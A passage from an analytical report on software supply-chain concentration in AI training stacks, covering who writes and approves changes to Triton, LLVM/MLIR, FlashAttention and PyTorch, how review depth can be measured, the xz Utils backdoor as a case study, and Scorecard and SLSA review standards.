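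OpenXLA's copy preserves a later part of the history. Ecosyste.ms found 3,379 commits by 371 people in it, with no commits from the year before late May 2026. Seven people made just over half of the commits, so the bus factor by share of contributions is 7. The eight core maintainers are all among the 15 most active committers and together made 1,671 commits, or 49%. The people who approve changes to the shared compiler have therefore written much of its code, which should help them recognise mistakes. If they left, the project would lose both authors and reviewers.

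Nvidia's biographies list OpenAI as the employer of Thomas Raoux, Peter Bell and Paweł Szczerbuk. With Tillet, that makes at least four of the eight core maintainers, so one employer accounts for at least half of these positions (an elephant factor of 1). If the other four each had a different employer, the Herfindahl index would be 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.31, and the effective number of employers would be 3.2. If they all worked for OpenAI too, both figures would be 1.

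The four known OpenAI employees made 1,106 of the commits in OpenXLA's copy, or 33%. OpenAI's share could be lower, because Tillet began the project before joining the company and Bell previously worked at Quansight, or higher, because other OpenAI employees may have contributed. Among the 30 most active committers, five have email addresses whose visible letters fit AMD, two have addresses that fit Meta and one has an address that fits Intel. Those eight people made 253 commits, or 7%, but many others used personal or hidden addresses.

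Many more people propose changes than approve them. According to Ecosyste.ms' 2024 statistics, 106 authors submitted 347 pull requests to Triton over the previous year, and these took an average of 12 days to close. Triton's maintainers tell contributors not to expect a quick response and reserve the right to put their own work ahead of reviews.

### The pinned version in PyTorch

TorchInductor writes kernels as Triton code, so PyTorch's packages require an exact version of Triton. For example, PyTorch 2.7.1 for Linux requires Triton 3.3.1, according to Red Hat's *Torch downstream build does not depend on Triton*. Red Hat's own build of PyTorch lacked this requirement, so people who get PyTorch from other suppliers won't necessarily get the same version of Triton.

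Installing PyTorch can also overwrite a version of Triton that a developer built from source. Triton's README includes a command to restore that version. A laboratory with a private copy therefore needs to check that its jobs are using it.

Any PyTorch core maintainer or member of Meta's superuser team can approve an update of the pin. PyTorch's *CODEOWNERS* file lists nine people to notify, one of whom also maintains Triton's CPU backend. An older version of the file also lists four of the nine for a separate AMD GPU pin, and PyTorch 2.6 had another pin for Intel's chips, with two owners. Chip makers' engineers may therefore hear about an update even if someone at Meta approves it.

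PyTorch can update its version of Triton by changing the commit identifier on a single line. OpenXLA's copy of Triton contains 964 more commits than Triton had in August 2024, and its last commit came at most about nine months later. If few of these commits are OpenXLA's own, Triton was gaining roughly 100 a month. At that rate, an update after two months would bring about 200 changes into PyTorch with one approval.

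PyTorch's tests provide a second check that can catch a new Triton version that crashes or gives wrong answers in a tested kernel. They are much less likely to catch a small loss of accuracy that appears only in a long training run.

In PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra*, Meta's engineers describe three levels of tests for their own version of Triton. Fast tests of individual kernels run on every change, while larger tests, which can include a distributed training job, run periodically. Production teams supply the most compute-intensive tests on request, and the owners of the affected areas must sign off on the results. A correctness test on one GPU may take seconds, but testing a whole job may occupy a cluster for hours.

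Even so, a bug in Meta's test system once silently stopped some of the fast tests from running. The engineers also acknowledge that a compiler team can't know every model that will use a new version.

### Ways around the core maintainers

Meta trains and runs models with its own version of Triton, fbtriton, so its engineers can fix bugs and add features without waiting for OpenAI. Meta can also refuse upstream changes, but it tries to keep fbtriton close to the main project. It measures how many days behind it is and uses AI agents to sort incoming commits. The agents group changes that appear safe into large bundles and keep complicated ones in sequence for closer attention. Most of what Triton's core maintainers approve therefore still reaches Meta, after additional tests.

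Developers can also use plugins to change how the compiler works without approval from Triton's core maintainers. PyTorch's *Triton Plugin Extensions* explains how the PyTorch build of Triton 3.7 can load extra compiler code while it runs. A plugin can add an optimisation, replace an existing one or take over the entire sequence of compilation steps on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. The user only has to install the plugin and set an environment variable to its location.

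Meta used this system to distribute TLX, its set of Triton extensions for controlling memory and overlapping calculations with data transfers, which previously required Meta's version of the compiler. *TorchTLX* (Simpson, 2026) describes the integration of TLX into TorchInductor, which can now choose TLX kernels for recent Nvidia and AMD chips. This reduces OpenAI's control over new features, but laboratories that use TLX also depend on the people who approve changes to it. An attacker who replaced a plugin file could also alter kernels without changing Triton's repository.

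An AI agent could eventually bypass much of the compiler. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa and Castes (2026) had an agent translate Triton kernels directly into PTX, Nvidia's low-level GPU language. On 12 common kernels and ten from recent papers, the agent's code ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of tuned Triton code. A translation error would affect one kernel instead of every kernel that uses the same compiler step. However, laboratories would have to trust the agent and the program that verifies its output. Costa and Castes extended an existing verifier for this purpose.

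### What LLVM and MLIR add

Triton defines its internal formats with MLIR, the LLVM project's toolkit for building compilers, and uses LLVM to generate GPU code. LLVM changes its programming interface without guaranteeing compatibility, so Triton works only with particular LLVM versions and records the exact commit it needs in `cmake/llvm-hash.txt`.

By pinning a version of Triton, PyTorch thus also pins a version of LLVM. When Triton's maintainers approve a new LLVM commit, they accept all the changes that LLVM's reviewers have approved since the last one, and PyTorch takes in those changes the next time it updates Triton. Meta's engineers count a new LLVM version among the risky changes that can slow down training or subtly alter a model's performance without causing an obvious failure. According to Triton's README, a single LLVM optimisation, loop strength reduction, which replaces slow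 calculations in loops with faster ones, can change the speed of certain kernels by up to 10%.

MLIR lists three maintainers for its core and others for individual components. These are the people to ask for reviews, but others may also approve changes. Adding the three to Triton's eight gives 11 named people across Triton and MLIR's core, not counting the maintainers of LLVM's GPU code generators. LLVM's maintainers add little protection against a bad change in Triton, because they don't have to review it, and their own mistakes could reach a Triton kernel.

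Chip makers also have a role at this level. In October 2025, a maintainer writing from an AMD address proposed being added as a code owner for the parts of MLIR that represent operations on AMD GPUs, which they already maintained (Drewniak, 2025, *Add myself to CODEOWNERS for AMD dialects*). AMD and OpenAI also work together on LLVM's code generation, so AMD's engineers can influence a Triton kernel through LLVM as well as through Triton's AMD backend.

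Raoux worked on MLIR at Google before joining OpenAI, so at least one of Triton's core maintainers has experience with the code underneath it. Many other compilers also use LLVM, so their developers may find a general bug before it reaches Triton, but they are less likely to find one that affects only GPU code.

For Nvidia chips, LLVM's PTX output must still pass through ptxas, Nvidia's closed-source assembler, which turns it into machine code. Nvidia employees approve changes to ptxas internally, and outsiders cannot count its authors or reviewers.

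## FlashAttention and other kernel libraries run by small teams

Compilers such as Triton have not replaced hand-written attention kernels, and FlashAttention is the best-known collection of them. It belongs to a research group at Princeton University led by Tri Dao, who wrote or co-wrote all four versions. Three people wrote just over half of the pull requests merged in the run-up to the first beta of version 4. There appears to be no public list of who can approve changes.

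### Exact attention without the full score matrix

Attention lets a model combine information from different tokens (words or parts of words). The model calculates three lists of *d* numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. For a text of *N* tokens, these lists form the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V. The program then computes:

S = QKᵀ ÷ √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

The matrix S contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each row of the output O is a weighted average of the values.

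The score matrix grows with the square of the text's length. In Nvidia's example, a text of 16,384 tokens needs a matrix with 268 million entries, which takes up 512 MB. The model needs a separate matrix for every text in the batch and every attention head (one of many copies of the operation that run side by side). A standard program writes each matrix to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back too. The GPU spends most of this time waiting for data.

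*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this traffic by splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory. Softmax divides each e^score by the sum of these terms over the whole row, which isn't available until the kernel has processed every block, so the kernel keeps running totals. In simplified form, it stores the highest score so far (*m*), the sum of e^(score − m), and the sum of the values weighted by the same terms. If a new block contains a higher score, the kernel multiplies both sums by e^(old m − new m) before adding the new terms. After the last block, it divides the second sum by the first.

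Suppose a row has scores 2 and 4 in its first block and 5 and 3 in its second, with corresponding values 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first block, *m* is 4 and the sums are 1.135 and 21.35. The second block raises *m* to 5, so the kernel multiplies both sums by e⁻¹, which gives 0.418 and 7.86. Adding the second block's terms brings them to 1.553 and 43.27, so the output is 43.27 ÷ 1.553, or about 27.9. Computing softmax over all four scores at once gives the same answer.

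The backward pass also needs the weights. The kernel saves a few numbers per row and recalculates the weights block by block instead of storing them. This takes more arithmetic but moves much less data. When Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes for GPT-2 medium, an older language model, operations rose from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

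Dao and colleagues proved that standard attention needs a number of memory accesses proportional to Nd + N², where N is the sequence length and d is the size of each attention head. For FlashAttention, the number is proportional to N²d²/M, where M is the size of the on-chip memory. This is far fewer accesses, because d² is usually much smaller than M. No exact method can improve on FlashAttention by more than a constant factor for every size of on-chip memory, so later versions have kept the basic method and fitted it more closely to new chips.

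Earlier attempts to speed up attention often approximated the result, which could make the model worse. FlashAttention computes standard attention, apart from rounding, so a lab could adopt it without redesigning its model. The lab could also train on longer texts, because the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, not the square of that length.

### A rewrite for each generation of chips

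Dao rewrote the code from scratch for version 2, using Nvidia's CUTLASS library. Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the rewrite roughly doubled the speed on A100 GPUs. On the next generation, the H100, version 2 used only 35% of the chip's capacity, so Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues developed FlashAttention-3. That version doesn't run on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because Nvidia replaced the instructions for matrix multiplication.

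Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashAttention-4* why simply translating the code to the new instructions would have produced a slow kernel. Blackwell's B200 chip multiplies matrices twice as fast as the H100 but calculates exponentials no faster. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with *d* = 128, the matrix multiplications take 1,024 clock cycles, and so do the exponentials that softmax needs. FlashAttention-4 works on two blocks at once, so one can use the matrix units while the other goes through softmax. It also calculates some of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. The kernel reaches 71% of the B200's theoretical maximum speed.

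A general-purpose compiler can't easily discover such a schedule, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. When FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for unusual forms of attention, came out, its kernels ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on H100s. Both later improved, but FlashAttention-3 improved more, and the figure fell to about 60%. PyTorch's developers considered the gap much worse on Blackwell. They extended FlashAttention-4 instead of building a competing kernel. When computation is the bottleneck, FlexAttention now runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as it did with its older Triton kernels.

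That decision made sense for PyTorch, but it means a project with hundreds of contributors now relies on a much smaller one for fast attention on the newest chips.

### Who wrote the four versions

| Version | Authors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | 5 | Universities |
| 2 (2023) | 1 (Dao) | University |
| 3 (2024) | 6 | Colfax Research (2), Nvidia (2), Meta (1), Princeton and Together AI (1) |
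| 4 (2026) | 6 | Princeton and Together AI (2), Meta (2), Nvidia (1), Colfax Research (1) |

Colfax Research is a group of mathematicians and scientists who write GPU kernels and train other companies' engineers. Dao co-founded Together AI, an AI company. If Princeton and Together AI count as one employer, version 4 has an elephant factor of 2 and an effective number of employers of 3.6. By this measure, it depends less on one company than Triton's core maintainers do.

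But the list of authors shows who designed the kernel, not who controls the repository. Colfax Research describes its own work as contributions to a project "headed by Tri Dao". The repository moved with Dao from HazyResearch's GitHub account to the account of Dao's own group, so neither Stanford, where Dao did a PhD, nor any company in the table owns the account.

According to Dao's personal website, Dao is a professor at Princeton and chief scientist at Together AI, and advises or has invested in 15 other companies, including Cognition and Thinking Machines. Dao asks readers of the site to assume a financial interest in all 15. Few maintainers disclose this much, and a table of employers would miss these advisory and investment ties.

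### Who writes and approves changes now

The release notes for the first beta of FlashAttention-4, which NewReleases reproduces, list 146 pull requests by 47 people, merged between version 2.8.3 and March 2026.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most active | 50 | 34% |
| Second | 16 | 11% |
| Third | 11 | 8% |
| Fourth | 8 | 5% |
| The other 43 | 61 | 42% |

The top three authors wrote 53% of the pull requests, so the bus factor by share of contributions is 3. Of the 47 authors, 34 had only one pull request each, and 36 were contributing for the first time. The project is clearly open to outsiders, but as of March most of them had not stayed long enough to learn the whole kernel.

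These counts are a rough guide to who knows the code. The most active contributor did not co-write the FlashAttention-4 paper, and several of that person's pull requests only updated the version of an Nvidia library. Ted Zadouri, the paper's first author, had four pull requests in the list, but they include the original backward pass for Blackwell. Dao had none, but may have written much more than the notes show, because they leave out changes that someone with write access commits directly.

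Most of the 146 entries don't list an employer. The contributions described by PyTorch, such as support for custom scores and for skipping empty blocks, closely match what the most active author submitted, so people who work on PyTorch probably wrote the largest share. The second most active author is Jay Shah of Colfax Research.

The people who approve changes are harder to identify. According to Ecosyste.ms, in mid-2024 the repository had a file listing its authors but no CODEOWNERS file or governance document. Dao AI Lab's GitHub page from the same year showed no public members. So, unlike PyTorch, the project had no published rule about who may approve a change or whether a change needs approval.

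GitHub's labels are weak evidence. GitHub marks the author of a pull request as a "member" if they belong to the organisation that owns the repository and as a "collaborator" if someone has invited them to work on it. In Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Dao-AILab / flash-attention issue stats*, from August 2025, only 8 of 140 pull requests had either label, so at most eight of the people who opened them had such a role. The count would miss anyone who approves changes without opening pull requests and anyone who gained the role later. An analyst could find the covering set by exporting the reviews of the 146 merged pull requests, although direct commits would have no review to export.

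Snyk, a security company, lists 190 "maintainers" for *flash-attn*, but this is probably the number of contributors. In August 2026 it also counted 1,016 open issues and 202 open pull requests, which is more pull requests than the March release notes list. Some are surely abandoned or obsolete, but the backlog suggests that people propose more changes than reviewers have time to handle.

### From the main branch to a training run

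Users can install FlashAttention from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Version 2 has its own package, `flash-attn`, which gets new releases only occasionally. DepScope's *flash-attn* lists one account that can publish the package, using an API token, a kind of password for programs.

Version 4 differs in that its maintainers don't have to publish each release by hand. Socket's *flash-attn-4* lists two maintainers for the package in June 2026. PyPI's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation* shows that a scheduled GitHub program built the 8 July release from the main branch. CERN's *Flash Attention 4*, a copy of the package's PyPI page, lists a new release every Wednesday from 17 June to 23 September.

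A change merged into FlashAttention-4 can be in the public package the next day, without the weeks that PyTorch allows between branch and release. The right to merge is therefore almost the same as the right to release. The installation command on PyPI doesn't specify a version, so anyone who sets up a new machine without pinning one will normally get the latest. Socket counted 213,991 downloads a week, though automated test systems probably account for many of them.

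The automatic process has one security advantage. PyPI records the commit each release came from, so outsiders can check the package against the public code. An attacker with a stolen API token could upload a package that doesn't match the repository.

FlashAttention-3 contains so many kernels that building it can take more than an hour, so PyTorch's developers worked with Dao and the team behind xformers, another library of attention kernels, to offer prebuilt packages on PyTorch's own server. PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels* says that FlashAttention-4 will stay on PyPI. Users who want FlexAttention to call FlashAttention-4 therefore have to install it separately, and PyTorch's maintainers review only the code that connects FlexAttention to it.

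| Route | Who checks an update | Does a change upstream arrive automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-4 from PyPI | People with merge rights in its repository | Yes, within about a week, unless the user pins a version |
| FlashAttention-3 from PyTorch | PyTorch developers who build the package | No, someone has to build and upload it |
| FlexAttention with FlashAttention-4 | PyTorch's maintainers for the connection, FlashAttention's for the kernel | Only when the user updates FlashAttention |
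| Vendored copy or fork | Whoever maintains the copy | No, someone has to import the change |
| cuDNN's own attention kernels | Nvidia employees | No, Nvidia has to write its own version |

A vendored copy in PyTorch or a laboratory's private fork gives a second group of people a chance to look at the code. It also delays fixes, because after FlashAttention's developers correct an error, the copy still has it until someone imports the correction.

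Some laboratories get attention kernels through a larger library, such as Nvidia's TransformerEngine. They depend on FlashAttention's reviewers if the library calls an installed copy of FlashAttention, and on Nvidia's if it calls cuDNN. Two laboratories with the same training framework can therefore rely on different people for their most important kernel, even if their setups differ by only one setting.

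cuDNN shares FlashAttention's ideas but not its code. Zadouri and colleagues worked with Nvidia's cuDNN team to add some of their techniques from versions 9.13 and 9.14 onwards. A typing error in FlashAttention wouldn't carry over to cuDNN, but a flaw in the shared method could.

### Which models use it

Reflection AI's Beam is the clearest example of a large training run with FlashAttention-4. The company ran its own tests, which gave it a check independent of FlashAttention's reviewers. The PyTorch team tested FlexAttention with the new kernel on Meta's Llama 3 70B, using 64 H100s. After 1,000 training steps, the loss was about 3.7, the same as in the comparison run. This makes a large error unlikely, but frontier training runs take many more steps on many more chips.

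Other models have influenced which features the library supports. Its documentation credits an engineer at Mistral AI with contributing the form of attention used in Mistral 7B, and engineers at the Chinese company Meituan with contributing a backward pass that gives identical results on every run. The library also supports a method of limiting attention scores that Google's Gemma 2 and xAI's Grok use, and FlashAttention-4 has kernels for the unusual head sizes of DeepSeek V3. This doesn't prove that these companies trained their models with the public package, since they could have used private kernels with the same features. Meta and xAI provided computing time for work on version 4, so they presumably expected to benefit from it.

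### Nvidia's CUTLASS and the smaller libraries

FlashAttention's small team can write such complex kernels partly because Nvidia maintains the tools they use. Its CUTLASS library provides ready-made parts for matrix multiplication and for arranging data on the chip. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 entirely in CuTe-DSL, the Python version of these tools. This reduced the time to compile a forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5.

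FlashAttention now has to follow Nvidia's changes. About ten of the 146 pull requests in the March release notes moved it to a newer version of an Nvidia library, one of them to avoid a crash. One merge can bring in many changes, as with PyTorch's updates of Triton.

These changes can also break code that used to work. According to Nvidia's release notes for CuTe-DSL, a function that copies data was missing an instruction, so programmers had added it themselves. Once Nvidia fixed the function, the instruction appeared twice, which could make a kernel malfunction. Nvidia told programmers to remove the one they had added and cited a correction in Quack, another library from Dao's group, as an example.

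CUTLASS is an Nvidia project, so Nvidia can assign new engineers to it if someone leaves, and has a commercial reason to do so. A university group has no comparable reserve of staff. But Nvidia also decides which chips and features CUTLASS supports, so FlashAttention's users still depend on Nvidia even though its contributors work for four different employers.

Little is public about who approves changes in some of the smaller libraries either. Flash-linear-attention provides kernels for linear attention, a family of methods whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. In August 2025, it had neither a *CODEOWNERS* file nor a governance document, according to Ecosyste.ms, so outsiders couldn't tell from published rules who was permitted to approve changes. In October 2026, Dao's group released kernels for training linear-attention models on Google's TPUs, which extends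 its influence to laboratories that don't use Nvidia's chips.

### How easily rivals could replace it

Laboratories that lost access to FlashAttention could switch to another kernel quickly. cuDNN supported Blackwell before FlashAttention did, and its newer versions are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. OpenAI's kernel team wrote a public version of FlashAttention-2, Triton's *Fused Attention*.

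Switching would slow training more if attention took up more of the training time. Suppose attention takes 20% of each step. If a replacement took 1.3 times as long, cuDNN 9.13's largest measured slowdown in the forward pass, the step would take 6% longer. At 2.7 times as long, the Triton kernel's largest slowdown in the same tests, the step would take 34% longer. For a run of 21.9 days, like Beam's, that would add 1.3 or 7.4 days. A laboratory would want to avoid the longer delay but could still train its model.

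Competing kernels also appear quickly. About six months after the FlashAttention-4 paper, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presented a kernel written with TLX, Meta's extensions to Triton. On FlashAttention-4's benchmark, it was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 cases. For causal attention, in which each token can use only earlier tokens, as in most language models, it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass but 8% faster in the backward pass.

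Much of the gain comes from a change to the running totals. Softmax gives the same weights whatever number is subtracted from all the scores in a row, so the new kernel subtracts a fixed number instead of the highest score so far and no longer has to rescale the earlier sums. If the number is badly chosen, the exponentials can become too large or too small for the computer to represent. The causal version therefore takes its number from the first block and includes a way to recover when that choice fails. A reviewer has to decide whether this protection covers every input that could occur in training, which is much harder than checking the formula.

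The experts behind this rival overlap with FlashAttention's, so laboratories can replace the code more easily than the people who understand it. Two of the rival's authors work at Meta, but the third is Shah, who also co-wrote FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4. Eleven people fill the 15 author positions on the papers about these three kernels. Developers of cuDNN also worked with the FlashAttention team, and developers of PyTorch joined it.

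The record suggests that small expert teams write excellent kernels. One person doubled FlashAttention's speed in version 2, and six people designed version 4. A kernel's memory use, timing and arithmetic affect one another, so a few people who understand all three can make better decisions than a large group whose members each know only one. Such teams can also work inside a large company, as Nvidia's cuDNN developers did when they caught up, helped by the FlashAttention team.

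### Few people can review the hardest parts

FlashAttention-4 divides the GPU's threads into groups that load data, multiply matrices, calculate softmax or correct earlier totals. These groups run at the same time and signal to one another when data is ready. If one reads too early, it may get an outdated value. This error, called a race condition, can appear on one run and disappear on the next, so a change to the code may pass its tests and still be wrong.

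The March release notes include fixes for race conditions in the Blackwell backward pass and another in shared memory. They also list an error in FlashAttention-3's mode for reproducible results, where the program used memory it had already released. The project fixed an integer overflow (a number too large for its allotted space) in FlashAttention-2 years after that version came out.

Rounding makes errors harder to recognise. By default, FlashAttention-4's backward pass adds some partial results in whatever order they arrive, and the order can change how the sum is rounded. Tests must therefore accept small differences, and a real mistake of the same size could pass. The kernel also has a slower mode that keeps the order the same every time. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) examines FlashAttention in connection with failed training runs, so even a mathematically exact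 method needs reviewers who understand rounding.

In April 2026, a month after the first beta, the project added automatic tests that run on a B200 GPU, according to NewReleases' *github Dao-AILab/flash-attention fa4-v4.0.0.beta8*. The tests reduce reviewers' work but can't cover every combination of text length, head size and timing.

Zadouri and colleagues expect the switch to Python to bring in more contributors. They say that people with a few months of GPU programming experience can now write useful extensions, and others have already added new forms of attention without changing the core. The switch helps people who write code more than those who review the core, because the difficult timing and memory decisions are the same in either language. *AVO* (2026), which describes using AI agents to search for better kernels, notes that improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep knowledge of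 the hardware and repeated debugging.

In its announcement, PyTorch thanks five people for work on the FlashAttention-4 kernel: Dao, Zadouri, Shah, Markus Hoehnerbach and Reuben Stern. When one of them changes the core, at most four others from that group can check it. Others at Nvidia, OpenAI and private laboratories could surely review such code, but they may not have the time or their employers' permission. Hoehnerbach is also the only person thanked for the PyTorch side of the integration.

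## How much checking an approval stands for

A covering set gives every approval the same weight, whether the reviewer studied the change for hours or approved it without opening the files. Public records contain several clues to how carefully the reviewer checked, but all of them can mislead.

### Clues in the record

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) used several such clues to study Google's Chrome browser and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. The study classed a review as rushed if it covered more than 200 lines of code an hour. It also counted changes that nobody discussed, changes approved only by the person who wrote them, and each reviewer's earlier work on the same code.

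| Clue | Possible sign of a nominal review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approval and lines changed | Quick approval of a large change | Most of the waiting time may not be reading time |
| Comments per change | Approval without a comment | Good code may need none |
| Self-merges | The author merges alone | Someone else may have approved the change first |
| Approvals by close colleagues | Two people approve most of each other's work | They may be the only two who know the code |
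| Reviews per person per week | More changes than one person could read | Many of the changes may be trivial |

At 200 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes three hours to read. A reviewer who approves it half an hour after it appears probably hasn't read it all, unless much of it is generated code or they saw an earlier draft. An approval after three days is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have spent two minutes on it. Lines per hour is also a poor measure when a change updates a pinned version. Five minutes spent on a one-line update of Triton is a rate of 12 lines an hour, which looks careful even if the update brings in 200 changes.

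Comments are easier to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a review substantive if it includes a human-written comment, and a silent approval if it doesn't. Bots wrote about half of the comments in the paper's data, so analysts have to remove those first. Even then, a comment may only concern a variable's name, and a silent approval on GitHub may follow a long discussion inside Meta or Google.

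An author merging their own change matters only if nobody else approved it. In PyTorch, approval and merging are separate steps, so an author can give the merge command after a colleague approves the change. Direct commits to FlashAttention are more worrying because they leave no public record of approval, though someone may have read the code privately.

A reviewer's workload can show that careful reading was impossible. If a maintainer approves 20 changes a week averaging 200 lines each, reading them at 200 lines an hour takes 20 hours, or half the working week. He et al. used medians to describe a typical reviewer's load because a few very active reviewers distorted the averages, but a measure of concentration needs to focus on those few.

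It is useful to recalculate the covering set using only the approvals that came with a comment. Suppose A approved 50 changes, B 30 and C 20, but A commented on only 5 of them, B on 25 and C on all 20. The covering set is A and B for all 100 approvals, but B and C for the 50 with comments. It still has two people, but A, who seemed the most important reviewer, is no longer one of them.

### Reviews and later defects

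Research gives these clues mixed support. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies in which defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less experience or knew the project less well. In another study it covers, files later found defective had received faster reviews from fewer people.

Krutauz and colleagues found a much weaker link between review and defects. They reanalysed Qt data from a study by McIntosh and colleagues, then applied the same method to five releases of Chrome. For each directory of code, they modelled the number of defects reported after release from the directory's size, its earlier defects, its number of authors and several measures of review. Leaving out the review measures reduced the share of variation in defects that the model explained only from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0, and from 61% to 60% for Chrome 39.

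The individual review measures were also unreliable predictors of defects. Rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1, but most of the review measures had no statistically significant effect in Chrome. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and such files tend to have more in future. A lack of discussion may therefore be a sign of a defect-prone file without causing its later defects.

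These results don't show that review is useless, because Chrome requires a review of every change and the study had no unreviewed code for comparison. Reviewers may also take more care over risky files, which would hide the benefit. But the results are a good reason not to rank the safety of PyTorch, Triton and FlashAttention by comment counts. There seems to be no comparable study of a machine-learning framework, and both projects' figures cover all defects, not just security vulnerabilities.

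A different method gives a rough idea of what share of bugs reviewers catch. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) traced bugs from popular open-source projects to the pull requests that introduced them. Reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the rest later. The true share caught in review is probably lower, because the data leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

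### The xz Utils backdoor

In 2024, a maintainer of xz Utils put a backdoor into the software, which many Linux systems use for compression. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparations back to October 2021, when a newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. Lasse Collin was then maintaining the software as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it. In the spring of 2022, several accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over the project. Collin answered that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could merge changes directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

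The attack came almost a year later. Jia Tan hid the backdoor in compressed test files, which a reviewer can't read like source code, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The altered build instructions that activated the backdoor were in the release package but not in the public repository, so even someone who had read every commit would have missed them. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands remotely on some Linux systems without logging in.

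Andres Freund, an outsider to the project, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes a test in which a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published the warning on 29 March, five weeks after the release, when few Linux distributions had the new version in their stable systems. Clean releases followed two months later, according to the project's own account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*.

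FlashAttention is the closest match to xz Utils among the major training libraries. It has a small core team, a backlog of proposals, no published approval rules and code that few people can review. But its leading developers are researchers with public careers, paid by employers or universities, not strangers known only by a username. PyPI also records the commit behind each FlashAttention-4 package, which would help expose build instructions that were only in the package. FlashAttention-2 has weaker protection against this trick.

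A patient newcomer could try the same approach elsewhere. A contributor can become a maintainer of PyTorch's build and test module with only six commits and a vote, though separate release managers publish the packages. Triton's maintainers are paid but short of time for reviews, so they might welcome a helpful volunteer. In XLA, an impostor would have to get a job at Google or take over an employee's account to give a change final approval.

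Freund's discovery also depended on luck. Engineers who run large training jobs measure speed closely and would notice an extra half second in every training step, but probably not one that occurred only once, at the start of a three-week job.

### What Scorecard and SLSA check

Scorecard, a free tool that rates the security practices of open-source projects, gives up to 10 points for code review. It examines about 30 recent commits and counts a change as reviewed if it was approved on GitHub or merged by someone other than the committer. It deducts seven points for a single unreviewed change by a person and another three if there are more. It deducts three points for unreviewed changes by bots. According to the documentation, a reviewer may miss malicious code, collude with its author or even be the author under another name.

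The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs Scorecard and offers its results through an API, but a high score would reveal little about the depth of review, because an approval without comments earns as many points as a careful one. PyTorch merged about 50 commits a day in the run-up to version 2.14, so the 30 commits Scorecard checks would cover less than a day's work. XLA could get a low score even if Google reviewed every line, because bots publish most of its changes after internal approval.

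Scorecard's test of employer diversity suits a busy project even less. For full marks, people from at least three companies must each have made five or more of the last 30 commits. In a project as large as PyTorch, those commits may come from 25 different people, none of whom made five.

The highest level of SLSA's *Source*, part of a set of software security standards, has a stricter rule. Two people whom the project authorises to approve changes must agree to every change in a protected branch, and they must approve the final version. SLSA (2025) reported adding this level to the draft standard that April.

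PyTorch's minimum of one approval satisfies SLSA's two-person review rule if the author is also a trusted person, but not if the author is an outside contributor. ezyang's merging tool could also break the rule, because Claude can add a correction after the maintainer has approved the change, and the second review would have to cover that correction. SLSA allows exceptions for trusted bots, such as those that copy code between repositories, so Copybara could publish Google's changes without a second public review. Users would still need evidence that two people had reviewed the changes inside Google.

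### Two approvers from one company

SLSA's rule doesn't require the two people to have different employers. Colleagues can catch each other's honest mistakes, but they offer less protection against an intruder in their company's systems or an order from its management.

Suppose two accounts each have a 1% chance of being compromised within a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If half of each account's risk instead comes from a break-in at the company that would expose both, that chance rises to about 0.5%, or 50 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show that even a modest shared risk can remove much of the benefit of a second approver.

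TorchDynamo's four listed maintainers all work for Meta, so two approvals from module maintainers would always come from the same company. For XLA, at least one of the two approvals would always come from Google, and both probably would for internal changes.

Having approvers from different employers doesn't guarantee independent review either. The people who know FlashAttention-4 best work for several organisations, but they wrote the kernel together and may share assumptions about it. Requiring the second approver to come from another company could also exclude the only other person able to judge a difficult kernel. The requirement makes more sense for files that take less specialised knowledge to review and have wide effects, such as PyTorch's merge rules, release scripts and pinned versions.

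### More code for the same reviewers

AI tools help people write code faster, so reviewers have more to read. He et al. studied this at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
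| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a substantive human review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

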